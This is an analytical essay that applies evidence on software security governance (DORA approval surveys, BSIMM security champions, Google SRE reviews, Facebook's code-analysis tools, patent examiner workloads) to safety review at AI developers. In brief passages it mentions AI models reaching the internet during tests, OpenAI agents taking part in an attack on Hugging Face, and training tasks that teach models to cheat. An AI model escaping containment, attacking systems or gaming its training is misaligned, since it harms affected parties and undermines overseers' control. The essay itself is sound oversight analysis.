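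Google has not yet published a memory-safety share for 2026. The Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported that Google's November update fixed 216 Android flaws, up from 25 in October. One month's total isn't enough to tell how many of the flaws involved memory, or whether AI tools are now finding flaws that had been there for years.

AI developers can use the same approach where they can state a rule exactly, as Anthropic did with its default block on outbound network traffic. But no compiler can reject a model for being dishonest, so for now developers have to keep looking for such faults case by case.

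### What would count as safety debt

An AI developer could keep a similar record of safety debt, meaning known problems with a model, its training or its safeguards that remain unresolved after a set deadline. Examples include a flawed training environment that stays in use after a reviewer has flagged it and an evaluation that staff know is running without a monitor.

Veracode's one-year deadline is too long for companies that release several major models a year. It would make more sense to count a problem as debt if it is still open when the next model comes out, with a much shorter limit for anything that could cause irreversible harm.

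Deciding when a problem is fixed would be harder for an AI developer than for a software developer. Retraining might reduce a bad behavior from 4% of tests to 1%, and the developer would have to decide beforehand whether 1% is good enough. It would also have to keep running the same test, because dropping the test could clear problems from its list without fixing them. Something similar happened in Veracode's data. Some customers had scanned the wrong files by mistake, and when they scanned the right ones, thousands of flaws vanished and the system marked them as fixed. The most extreme 0.01% of cases accounted for more than a tenth of all recorded repairs until Veracode removed them.

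Anthropic has published some of the data such a measure would need, including the share of training environments it flagged during its April freeze. But outsiders can't calculate a half-life without knowing when it found and fixed each problem. AI developers may well track these dates internally. They could publish the number of open problems by age and severity without giving attackers useful details, but they would also have to say how much testing they had done, because otherwise the developer that looked hardest for problems would appear to have the most debt.

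## Surveys of software teams on approvals, review and speed

Scan data can show how long a flaw stayed open, but not who approved the code or whether the approval helped, so researchers mostly ask staff about these. The best-known surveys come from DORA (originally DevOps Research and Assessment), which grew out of research that began in 2013 and has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. DORA advises companies to stop sending software changes to outside boards for approval. If that advice also applied to new AI models, it would be an argument against the central safety gate.

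### How DORA measures speed and stability

DORA surveys people who work in or near software delivery about the main application they work on. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) draws on almost 1,000 responses, and its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses and 78 interviews. Respondents estimate five things, usually by picking a range.

| Measure | What DORA asks | Group |
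|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | How long finished code takes to reach users | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | How often the organization releases changes | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | How long it takes to restore service after a change damages it | Throughput |
| Change fail rate | What share of changes degrade service and need a fix or reversal | Instability |
| Rework rate | What share of releases were unplanned and fixed a bug that users faced | Instability |

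DORA now counts recovery time as speed, but for years classed it as stability, according to Harvey (2026) in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*. The first survey, in 2014, had four measures. The change fail rate didn't correlate with the other three, so DORA left it out of that year's overall score. DORA later paired the change fail rate with recovery time as measures of stability, and added the rework rate in 2024. An older claim that a practice harms "stability" may therefore mean only that teams using it recovered more slowly.

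DORA's most famous finding is that faster teams are also more reliable. In 2019 the top group released several times a day and typically had a change fail rate of 0–15%, the lowest range. The bottom group released between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of its changes failed. But the fail rates of the two middle groups did not differ significantly, even though one released daily to weekly and the other weekly to monthly. So releasing more often need not make software less reliable, but it didn't clearly make it more reliable for the middle groups.

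DORA gives a 3% margin of error for 2019. That figure assumes a random sample, but DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organizations familiar with DevOps. Comparisons between years are even less reliable. The top group grew from 7% of teams in 2018 to 20% in 2019, and at least some of that growth may be because different people answered each year.

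### Approval by outside boards and managers

Many companies have a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves changes before they go live. Some set one up after a series of failures, and others because regulations require someone other than the author to approve each change.

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim argued against change advisory boards in their book *Accelerate* (2018), which used survey data from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they report that teams needing outside approval had longer lead times, released less often and recovered more slowly, but had no different change fail rate. They concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

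The 2019 survey pointed the same way. Respondents whose organization required approval from an outside body or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the slowest, least reliable group. That group was only 12% of the sample. If half of all respondents had such a process, about 17% of them would be in the bottom group, against 7% of the rest, so most teams with formal approval were still doing reasonably well. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failed changes. (One sentence in the 2019 report describes earlier research as finding a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates, which would mean that approval worked. It is probably a slip, since the next paragraph cites the same research for the opposite.)

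DORA's explanation is that approvals slow teams down, so they save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail and can do more damage. DORA says its data supported this. It is plausible, since a programmer who has to wait two weeks for a board's approval has good reason to submit ten changes at once.

But the survey can't show that boards caused the slowness. A company with a fragile system has good reasons both to appoint a board and to release carefully. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, and this could hide a real benefit of the boards. For example, boards might cut the failure rate of troubled teams from 30% of changes to 20%, the same rate as healthier teams without boards. The survey would then find no difference in failure rates, even though the boards were preventing a third of the troubled teams'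 failures.

The 2019 survey's answer ranges were also wide. If a board had cut a team's failures from 12% of changes to 3%, the team would still have been in the 0–15% range, so the survey was poor at detecting improvements in teams that were already fairly reliable.

The results also depend on what respondents meant by approval. DORA's *Survey Questions* asks whether a senior manager must approve significant changes and whether an outside body must approve production changes, but not whether the approvers test anything or ever refuse. The survey therefore can't distinguish a manager who signs forms once a week from a team of specialists that spends two weeks attacking the product.

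*Accelerate* compared four arrangements: outside approval of every change, outside approval of high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, teams with peer review or no approval process performed better, and teams with outside approval of every change performed worse. Outside approval of only high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. This last result gets less attention but is the most relevant to AI, because a gate for major model releases is much closer to approving only high-risk changes than to having a board approve every change.

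### Peer review and automated checks

DORA recommends replacing the board with peer review and automation. Another team member reads and approves each change, and the development platform records who approved it. Automated tests run on every change, and fixed limits block some changes even if the reviewer approves them, such as one that would raise computing costs above a set amount. After release, the team monitors for problems so it can quickly reverse a bad change.

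A colleague understands the code and can often review a change the same day, while a distant board may do neither. The record of the colleague's approval also satisfies the rule that nobody should control a change from start to finish, so DORA thinks even banks and government agencies can use peer review. But a colleague on the same team has the same deadline and often the same manager. DORA's questions don't measure what a company loses when reviewers are less independent, and the controlled studies discussed later cover how many faults reviewers catch.

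DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises companies to flag high-risk changes early and examine them more closely, because reviewers can't concentrate on the changes that need it if every change goes through the same process. It also keeps a role for the board in decisions that weigh launch dates against business risk. Releasing a powerful new model is such a decision, so citing DORA against a model-release gate goes well beyond what DORA recommends.

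The automation company Puppet, which had published the 2014 survey, ran its own survey in 2019 on how far companies had built security into each stage of software delivery. In the survey, friction between security and delivery staff was higher at companies midway through this process than at those that had just begun or had gone furthest. A plausible reason is that two groups that used to meet only at the end now have to argue about priorities throughout. But the survey compared different companies at one point in time, so it can't show whether friction rises and then falls within a single company. If it does, a manager who judges an embedding program by how well people get along in its first year might cancel it too early.

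### What AI coding tools do to review

By mid-2025, 90% of DORA's respondents used AI at work, and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive. Among respondents in similar circumstances, those who had adopted AI more reported higher throughput but also more instability.

A year earlier, DORA had estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. It thinks throughput has since improved because people have learned to use the tools and the tools have got better. That may be right, but the change could also reflect DORA's redesigned measure of AI adoption for 2025 and a different set of respondents. The instability finding is more reliable because higher AI adoption was associated with more instability in both years.

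The new measure combines how much people rely on AI, how much they trust it and how often they turn to it first. Enthusiasts will score highly and may also rate their own work generously, which could inflate the findings on productivity and code quality. Generous self-rating is a poor explanation for the instability, though, since enthusiasts would presumably report fewer failures.

DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where people used more AI. Instability was still associated with burnout and worse products. DORA was testing some people's argument that instability hardly matters if AI lets teams fix faults faster.

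These answers are already old for such a fast-changing technology. In 2025, 61% of respondents said they never used AI agents that work in the background without direct oversight, so the survey mostly describes people using chatbots and code completion. DORA does not appear to have published a new annual survey in 2026. Its *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating costs and returns that relies on the 2025 findings for instability. According to InfoQ (2026), the guide includes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking AI output, and warns that more code can overwhelm manual review gates. *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey's qualitative analysis of software engineers' experience, reports that the time saved writing code often goes into auditing it.

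None of this shows how long changes wait for a reviewer, and the closest figures don't agree. A table in DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief* gives DORA's 2024 estimate that code review got 3.1% faster for each 25% increase in AI adoption. The blog post *Acceleration whiplash* cites a year-long study of 300 engineers at a large technology company, in which review cycles became 31.8% shorter with well-integrated AI. If a review cycle includes the wait, those reviewers were either keeping up or reading less carefully, and we can't tell which from the figure.

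Data from CircleCI, whose systems automatically build and test software, suggests that work is piling up somewhere. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* reports that average throughput rose 59% in a year, but that the gains were heavily concentrated in the top 5% of teams. By August 2026, activity on feature branches, where programmers prepare changes before merging them into the main program, had risen 40% since the first quarter. Yet most teams were not delivering faster, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter about CircleCI's data. A review bottleneck would produce this pattern, but so would programmers starting more projects with AI and abandoning them, and it isn't possible to tell which happened from build records alone.

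In the same data, the success rate of builds on the main program has recovered from a five-year low in early 2026. Teams also run more checks per build than before, yet builds finish faster. Automated checking therefore seems to be adapting better than the rest of the process.

Teams surveyed by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also described strain on their reviews, according to Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (October 2026). Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). A 3% gain in review speed would hardly matter against that increase. Spotify responded with changes to testing, monitoring, automated maintenance and its ability to reverse bad releases, which is close to what DORA recommends.

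People's reports of their own workload may be unreliable. The 2025 DORA report cites a METR study in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. People can evidently get even the direction of a change wrong. Deployment frequency is easier to report accurately because each release is a distinct event, but people easily misjudge time spent in review. Timestamped review records would be much better evidence, and any company that uses a modern code platform already has them.

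### Which findings apply to model releases

DORA's definition of failure is the biggest obstacle to applying its findings to AI. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades service and someone has to repair it. In 2025, 57% of respondents said they usually restored service within a day, and about 85% within a week. The question about recovery time has no answer for harm that nobody can repair, such as the theft of a model's weights. The definition also leaves out faults that don't disrupt the service. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably not have counted as a failed change, since OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test and no release had broken anything.

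DORA found that teams with better internal platforms, the shared tools that developers use to test and release software, reported better performance but slightly more instability. DORA suspects that these teams accept more small failures because failures have become easy to reverse. That trade is reasonable for a music app or an AI developer's chat interface, but not for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

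Rare disasters also barely affect averages. A gate that stopped one catastrophe in every 10,000 releases would lower the change fail rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. A team that released every week would wait about 190 years, on average, for the gate to stop one. DORA's finding that approval did not reduce failures is therefore not evidence about whether a gate prevents catastrophes.

DORA's advice applies much better to the ordinary software inside an AI company. Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests because of a configuration mistake, which a board reading a change request could easily have missed. An automated test that tries to connect to the internet, and stops the evaluation if the connection succeeds, would have been more likely to catch it.

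The finding on clear procedures probably applies here too. Respondents who knew every step needed to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in DORA's top group. By itself, this is weak evidence that clear procedures improve performance, because good teams may write clearer rules. But writing down who can stop an evaluation and who can restart it takes almost no effort, and OpenAI's account of what happened in July suggests that its staff would have benefited from such a document.

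The argument about large batches is harder to apply to AI models. A developer can't split a new model into many small releases, because the model's abilities come from one long training process. But the developer can test intermediate versions, so that the final reviewers don't have to discover everything in the last two weeks.

Even when a failure is recoverable, teams need to practice recovering from it. In 2019, only 40% of DORA's respondents said they tested disaster recovery on their live systems at least once a year. An AI developer that counts on withdrawing a model quickly should rehearse withdrawing one that customers' software already depends on.

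## Field studies of security staff placed in delivery teams

DORA's surveys compared approval by outsiders with approval by teammates, but many companies take a middle course, embedding security specialists in development teams or asking a developer on each team to take on part-time security duties as a security champion.

One reason for placing security staff in delivery teams is impatience with central teams. Beckers, Martin and Ozmore, who worked at Siemens, Boeing and Veracode, quote a product manager who said security staff were "like helicopter parents" because they flew in, objected loudly, and left the team to work out what to do about everything they had forbidden. The evidence on whether embedding works better comes from interviews, case studies and company records. These show well how embedding succeeds or fails from day to day, but few compare similar teams with and without it.

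### How many specialists companies have

The largest record of security staffing is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study of corporate security programs that began in 2008. Assessors interview about 20 people at each company and record which of about 120 security activities the company carries out. For the latest edition, the security company Black Duck (2026) assessed 111 organizations with a combined 223,700 developers.

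Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) counted about 3,600 security specialists, 7,500 champions and 270,000 developers at 130 companies, or one specialist for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36. The specialist ratio was almost the same in earlier editions, at 1:73 in 2019 and 1:75 in the edition before, according to Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019). According to InformIT, security groups at the first 26 companies studied averaged 1.13% of the size of the development group, or about one specialist for every 88 developers.

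However, developers' output has changed. If AI triples the code each developer writes, a specialist who covers 75 developers is responsible for as much new code as one who used to cover 225.

The averages also make champions look more common than they are. In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams analyzed BSIMM records of 211 companies up to April 2020. The median company had 800 developers and six specialists. At least half the companies had no champions, while the top tenth had 78 or more.

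BSIMM doesn't count break-ins or unfixed flaws, so it can't show whether one security specialist per 75 developers is enough. Olson's rough estimate that safety staff make up 3.4% of employees at four AI organizations looks generous compared with that ratio. But the estimate probably includes researchers who are still looking for new methods, while security specialists mostly apply known ones.

The ratio may not even be the right thing to look at. Weir and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.14) between the number of developers per specialist and how many activities the security group carried out. The combined number of specialists and champions, on a logarithmic scale, had a much stronger correlation of 0.69. (The article says this explains 69% of the variation, but the right figure is the square of the correlation, about 48%.)

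A likely reason is that a lot of security work takes about the same effort whatever the size of the organization. One person can write a coding standard for 100 developers or for 10,000. By the same logic, an AI developer with three safety staff can't properly cover evaluation, security and alignment, however few engineers it employs.

### Champions alongside central teams

Companies with security champions do more security work by BSIMM's measure. Black Duck reports that 13 of the 15 highest-scoring companies in the 2020 edition had champions, averaging 269 per company. Synopsys, BSIMM's former publisher, found that companies with champion programs scored 25% higher on average.

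Part of this is circular, because creating and training a champion group are activities that raise the score. But they are only a few of the about 120 activities, so they can't explain the whole difference. Companies that can spare 269 developers for part-time security duties probably also spend more on everything else.

These records offer little evidence that champions let companies shrink the central security team. Security groups and developers both did more, although Weir, Migues and Williams had expected security groups to do less for developers as developers did more themselves. The share of companies with a board to review security standards rose from 27% in 2015–16 to 52% in 2019–20. By 2023, about 91% of the companies in BSIMM had security checkpoints, so most of those with champions must have had them too.

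*Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed study, used 322 assessments of 211 companies to examine what developers did. Between 2015 and 2020, developers' use of activities that prevent flaws roughly doubled, while their use of activities that detect flaws rose by about 30%. The study also concludes that security professionals were policing developers less. This conclusion is less convincing because one of the abandoned activities it cites is mandatory code review, which companies had dropped in 13% of repeat assessments but newly adopted in 20%.

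The raw records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the calculations, and two of the four authors worked for Synopsys, which ran the assessments. All the companies had volunteered for an expensive assessment and already had a security group. Weir and colleagues acknowledge most of this and warn against extending the results to other kinds of organization.

### How champions get their role and their time

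*Empowerment of Security Engineers through Security Chartering in Visma* (Iovan, Cruzes and Johansen, 2020) is the most detailed published account of a champion program. Visma, a Norwegian software company where two of the three authors worked, had more than 11,000 employees and about 300 development teams at the time. Every team chose at least one "security engineer", Visma's name for a champion, who generally had 20% of their working time for security. On paper, 300 people at 20% equal 60 full-time staff.

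Visma held nine two-hour feedback sessions with 78 participants between July and October 2019, and only some of the security engineers said they had enough time for security work. Some teams left allotted hours unused, either because they had a large backlog of other work or because nobody felt entitled to put security first. Teams where the engineer or manager could set priorities sometimes spent more than the allotted 20%.

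The teams that used their hours scored better on Visma's index of security maturity. That index gives penalty points for skipped security activities, so a worse score shows that a team skipped more of them, but not that its product was less secure.

Visma recommended choosing volunteers as security champions, but some managers had to appoint someone. Iovan and colleagues observed that appointees were generally less interested in security or knew less about it, and could find the introduction to the role overwhelming. *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (2023), a later study of Visma by Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, surveyed 73 champions and interviewed 11 people. It also found that volunteers and appointees differed notably in their motivation and in how they described their tasks.

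A company may need more than volunteers, because they may come from teams that already have spare time and an interest in security. In *Security Champions*, published by OWASP, a nonprofit that promotes software security, a practitioner describes running a program for four years at a company with more than 15 teams. Volunteering left some teams without a champion, and the company later added an incentive. An AI developer would have the same problem if nobody on its busiest capability team wanted the job.

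### What changed in the teams, and why programs fade

Appointing a security champion doesn't reliably change how a team works. Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed five teams at a large e-commerce company that had appointed champions. They assessed each team's security practices and held 15 interviews. Adoption varied widely between the teams, and so did the champions' knowledge and commitment. But the champions agreed that neither the company's security experts nor its managers supported them enough.

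Five teams are too few to show how much of the variation came from the champions themselves. But the complaint about support is common. *Enabling Security Champions* (Opdenbusch, 2025) lists obstacles that researchers have found, including lack of time, conflicting responsibilities, missing management support and no clear security goal. The failed example in OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* is a company that handed out the title of champion mainly to impress stakeholders. It gave its champions checklists but no training, time or budget.

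The usual advice on security champions is based on little research. *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023) found only 11 studies on setting up and maintaining champions, and derived 14 steps and 32 recommended actions from them.

Some programs fade because participants get bored. Opdenbusch, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, attended one company's fortnightly champion meetings, where a speaker did most of the talking and the champions asked few questions. After a workshop on the program's purpose and five days of training in secure coding, the company put the champions into small groups with their own projects. The whole group now meets every four weeks to compare progress. Opdenbusch gives no figures on whether these changes made the software safer, though they sound like an improvement. Visma had also found low engagement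 in its fortnightly online meetings, which is partly why it added the smaller feedback sessions.

BSIMM's records suggest that champion groups are much less stable than central ones. Of 70 companies assessed more than once, many had created or abandoned a champion group between assessments. The assessors didn't record why. None of the 70 appeared to have closed its central security group for good, but this is weak evidence of stability, because a company needs such a group to take part in BSIMM.

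### How Google's reliability engineers limit their own workload

Google has long had specialists, called site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. They work closely with the developers of a service but have their own managers. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google staff, explains how these engineers kept developers from giving them more work than they could handle.

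Before the reliability engineers would take over a service, it had to pass a production readiness review. It went roughly as follows:

1. The reliability engineers and the developers agreed on how reliable the service had to be and what the review would cover.
2. The reliability engineers studied the service and compared it with a checklist based on past failures. They asked, for example, whether an update could affect too much of the system at once, and whether the service reported its errors to a central log.
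3. The two groups ranked the problems and fixed the important ones together.
4. The reliability engineers trained the rest of their team to run the service.
5. They gradually took over responsibility for it, and kept improving it as the software and its traffic changed.

Google reserved this treatment for important services. Developers of other services ran their own, with the help of documentation and occasional advice.

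Google also limited its reliability engineers to spending 50% of their time on operational work, such as answering alerts, handling tickets and doing routine tasks by hand. They were to spend the rest on engineering projects, many of which would reduce routine work. When a team went over the limit, managers could send tickets back to the developers or put developers on call. According to the book, routine work took up about a third of the engineers' time on average, although some individuals reported up to 80%.

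The cap protects the hours that disappear first in Repenning and Sterman's capability trap. It also gives developers a reason to write software that breaks less often, because some of the extra work comes back to them.

In extreme cases, the reliability engineers could "give back the pager", leaving the developers to answer every alert until the service met the agreed standard again. According to the book, this rarely happened because the two groups could nearly always reduce the load together. Knowing that it could happen may have helped them agree.

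AI developers could copy the cap fairly directly, for instance by guaranteeing evaluators half their week to build better tests. Letting reviewers hand work back would be riskier. When Google's reliability engineers drop a service, its developers still run it and deal with the consequences if they neglect it. If safety reviewers hand back a batch of training environments, the capability team might train on them unreviewed. The right to refuse work protects safety only if the work then stops, as it did for the environments Anthropic flagged during its April freeze.

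### From reviewing each service to supplying shared tools

Even with these protections, the reviews became a bottleneck. Taking on one service required two or three reliability engineers for two or three quarters, and developers often had to wait several quarters for a review to begin. Google was also splitting its software into many smaller services, so requests kept increasing, and experienced reliability engineers were hard to hire.

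Reviewers kept finding the same weaknesses, and each team was fixing them in its own way. Google first responded by involving reliability engineers while developers were still designing each service. This avoided some expensive repairs, but every project still needed specialists.

The larger change was to build the recurring fixes into shared software frameworks. Developers who used a framework automatically got standard ways to record errors, handle overload and monitor the service. Reviewers only had to check what was specific to each service, and one engineer could usually onboard a service within a quarter.

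The old process took four to nine engineer-quarters per service, and the new one took about one. Twelve engineers who did nothing else could take on about 48 services a year instead of five to 12. The real gain must have been smaller, since someone had to build and maintain the frameworks.

Google also divided the ongoing work differently. Reliability engineers supported the shared platform, while developers answered alerts about bugs in their own code. Without this split, the reliability engineers would have taken on services faster and then received more alerts than they could handle.

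Google reported these figures about its own practice, and the book doesn't compare similar services with and without the frameworks. But the mechanism is simple enough to be believable, and it resembles what happened when Android moved new code to memory-safe languages. An AI developer could build similar frameworks for the logging and scoring code in its training environments, though people would still have to judge whether a task teaches a model to cheat in some new way.

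### Responsible-AI staff who rely on persuasion

Reliability engineers have an advantage over safety staff because everyone notices when a service is down. Staff who work on the ethics of AI products usually have to persuade colleagues that a problem exists.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations about responsible AI work, which covers matters such as fairness and harm to users. Companies most often acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Much of the work depended on individuals who did it on top of their official jobs, and their employers' performance measures gave them little credit for it. Participants in a related workshop discussed how important it was for someone to be able to veto an AI system.

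Two years later, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) reported similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study based on 25 interviews. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support for new practices inside the company, as founders do with investors. The workers struggled to get attention in an environment organized around product launches. They also found it hard to quantify their concerns, while product teams had numerical targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this problem for any work that is difficult to measure.

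Frequent reorganizations made things worse. A worker with no formal authority depends on knowing which manager will listen, and loses that knowledge whenever the manager moves. Ali and colleagues found that raising ethical problems carried considerable personal risk, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds. These findings give reason to worry about OpenAI's repeated reorganizations of its safety staff.

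The comparison has limits. People who feel ignored may be more willing to give interviews, and neither study can establish whether product managers were right to reject particular requests. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also have a written framework with thresholds, which many ethics workers lacked. Showing that a model has crossed a published threshold is easier than arguing that a feature is unfair, but it only helps if crossing the threshold obliges someone to act.

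### When closeness helps and when it hurts

The case for embedding is strongest when a problem needs local knowledge and the team is willing to fix it. A security engineer at Visma knows the product and can adapt a general rule so that colleagues will follow it. Embedded staff can also object earlier, though none of these studies measured how much time that saves.

A champion whom the team trusts will also hear about shortcuts that nobody would admit to an auditor. But the champion may hesitate to report them, because colleagues will resent it and the manager who wants the release also writes the champion's performance review. Embedded specialists who report to a manager outside the team are better protected, but even they can come under pressure, as Boeing's in-house certification staff did.

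Embedded staff can also become isolated from one another. Each sees one project and may not know that a colleague elsewhere has seen another part of the same problem, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Putting a safety specialist in every team would not have helped there unless the specialists compared notes and someone was responsible for combining what they had found.

So it makes sense for embedded staff to find problems and advise on them, and for someone outside the team to make decisions about serious or irreversible risks. The BSIMM companies largely work this way, though they probably arrived at it gradually more than they planned it.

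### Conditions in programs that lasted

Visma's program had run for almost three years by 2020 and was still going when researchers surveyed its champions for the 2023 study. The company in OWASP's account kept its program for four years. Google's reliability engineers had been working for more than a decade when they published their book.

Management support comes up in all three cases. Visma's managers agreed to set aside a fifth of the security engineers' time, and Google's managers enforced the 50% cap. At the company in OWASP's account, the organizer's first challenge was persuading managers to pay for the program. By contrast, the e-commerce champions whom Gutfleisch and colleagues interviewed had the title but not that support.

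The programs at Visma and Google also had support from a central group. Visma's central team trained the security engineers, answered their questions and changed the training after they asked for more depth. Google's reliability engineers could move between teams and reuse each other's solutions. A lone security champion has nobody to ask about an unfamiliar flaw and nobody to take over if they leave, so OWASP tells companies to plan for champions changing jobs.

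Security staff in delivery teams also need limits on their duties. Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* attributes failures partly to vague duties that keep growing, although this is a consultancy's opinion rather than a study. Visma's security engineers had identifiable duties, including assessing their product, adding security tools to the build process and checking reported flaws.

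The surviving programs share these conditions, but companies rarely write about programs that disappeared, and some of those may also have had generous managers and a good central team. Still, Visma's teams left hours unused, which suggests why a time allowance is not enough by itself. A security engineer with a full backlog had to ask permission to use the time, whereas Google's reliability engineers could send excess work back.

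## Experiments and statistical studies of reviewers and risk officers

Security engineers at Visma who left their allotted hours unused may have lacked permission, interest or skill. These reasons are hard to distinguish through interviews, but experiments and large data sets sometimes make it possible. The most useful studies cover programmers, patent examiners, drug reviewers and banks. None involves people who check AI models, but they show what tends to happen when a reviewer gets a clearer instruction, fewer hours or a higher rank.

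### Telling reviewers what to look for

Programmers who review code might miss security flaws because they can't recognize them or aren't looking for them. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested these two explanations in an online experiment with 150 people, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of website registration code, in which the researchers had planted two flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

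Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group got no special instruction, and the other three heard that the researchers were interested in security. Of those three, one also got a checklist of 22 general questions, and another got a checklist of seven questions that were all relevant to this code.

| Group | People | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
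| No special instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and seven-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

In the study by Braz and colleagues, 72% of people who got the instruction found at least one flaw, compared with 24% of those who didn't. The instruction made people three times as likely to find a flaw, which is a very large effect for something that takes almost no effort. Braz and colleagues report the effect as "eight times more likely", but that figure is a ratio of odds.

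Many people who were not given the instruction said they had focused on other things, such as whether the code was easy to read. One assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". Rasmussen described this problem, in which people relax one layer of protection because they trust another.

The checklists made no measurable difference, but the groups were small. For the MD5 flaw, the results are compatible with the short checklist changing detection by anything from a 13-point drop to a 28-point rise, in percentage points. A checklist also can't replace knowledge. One participant with a checklist considered the use of MD5 and judged it a good choice.

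Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 didn't finish. If careless people were more likely to give up when asked to think about security, the instruction would look more effective than it was. But the four groups ended up similar in size, so this probably explains little of the threefold difference. A more serious limitation is that the experiment can't show whether people looking for security flaws overlooked other faults, because the researchers had tried to remove all other faults from the code. If an AI developer tells a reviewer to look for cheating in training tasks, the reviewer might well pay less attention to tasks that simply don't work.

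Even with the instruction, more than half the participants missed the log flaw. Those who spent longer on the review were more likely to find it, and those interrupted for longer were less likely to. However, review times were not randomly assigned, and writing up a flaw takes time, so finding the flaw may have made the review longer.

### Showing warnings while the work is still open

Facebook found that the timing of a warning can matter as much as its content. The company's Infer program looks for likely bugs in code without running it. At first, Infer examined Facebook's entire Android app every night. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 of the issues it found and assigned each to the programmer who seemed best able to fix it. The programmers fixed almost none, although the team thought that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

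The team then had Infer check each change when a programmer submitted it for review and post its warnings as comments next to those of human reviewers. Programmers fixed more than 70% of the problems reported this way, even though the analysis and the rate of false alarms were the same as before.

Facebook's programmers gave two explanations. Someone who gets a warning about old code has to leave their current task and work out what the old code does, whereas during a review they already have the code in mind. It is also clearer during a review who should fix the problem, since the person who wrote old code may have left the company. Infer aims to finish within about 20 minutes, because after an hour the programmer may have moved on to another task.

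This was a change of practice, not an experiment, and the two sets of warnings differed somewhat. The nightly list covered code already in the app, while the comments covered only problems that a new change would introduce. Programmers may reasonably worry less about a bug in code that has run for a year without obvious trouble. The figures also come from the people who built Infer, and they count fixes without measuring how much harm each fix prevented. But a jump from almost zero to 70% is too large to dismiss, and the programmers' explanations are believable.

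A separate list of warnings can work if it is somebody's job to read it. Another Facebook tool, Zoncolan, looks for security and privacy flaws. It posts its most reliable warnings directly on the programmer's change and sends less certain ones to a security engineer on call. Everything else goes on a list for security engineers to review. In one six-month period, Zoncolan caught 211 severe flaws during code review, and engineers found another 122 by working through the list.

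Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that an individual engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and could miss an important warning among minor ones.

An AI developer could use the same approach for training environments by running its automated checks while the author is still writing the task. Anthropic had the creators of its flawed environments repair them during the April freeze, when some had presumably moved on to other work.

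### Less time for each patent

The best evidence on reviewers' time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions to study what happens when reviewers have less time. It analyzed more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. It compared each examiner with the same person earlier in their career, so differences between lenient and strict examiners don't affect the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior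 examiners don't simply get the better ones.

Patent examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. Their grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points from grade 7 to grade 14. The average grant rate across all applications was 68%. When Frakes and Wasserman adjusted separately for years of experience, the increase was 10.3 points.

A promotion also brings higher pay, and at the top two steps it brings the right to sign some or all decisions without a senior colleague's approval. Pay is an unlikely explanation, because examiners also get raises within a grade, and grant rates fell among those who stayed in a grade long enough. The right to sign doesn't explain much either, because grant rates rose by about two points at each of the two promotions that expanded it and by three to four points at each of the four that didn't. The top two promotions also cut hours by less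 than the other four, so the loss of time fits the pattern fairly well.

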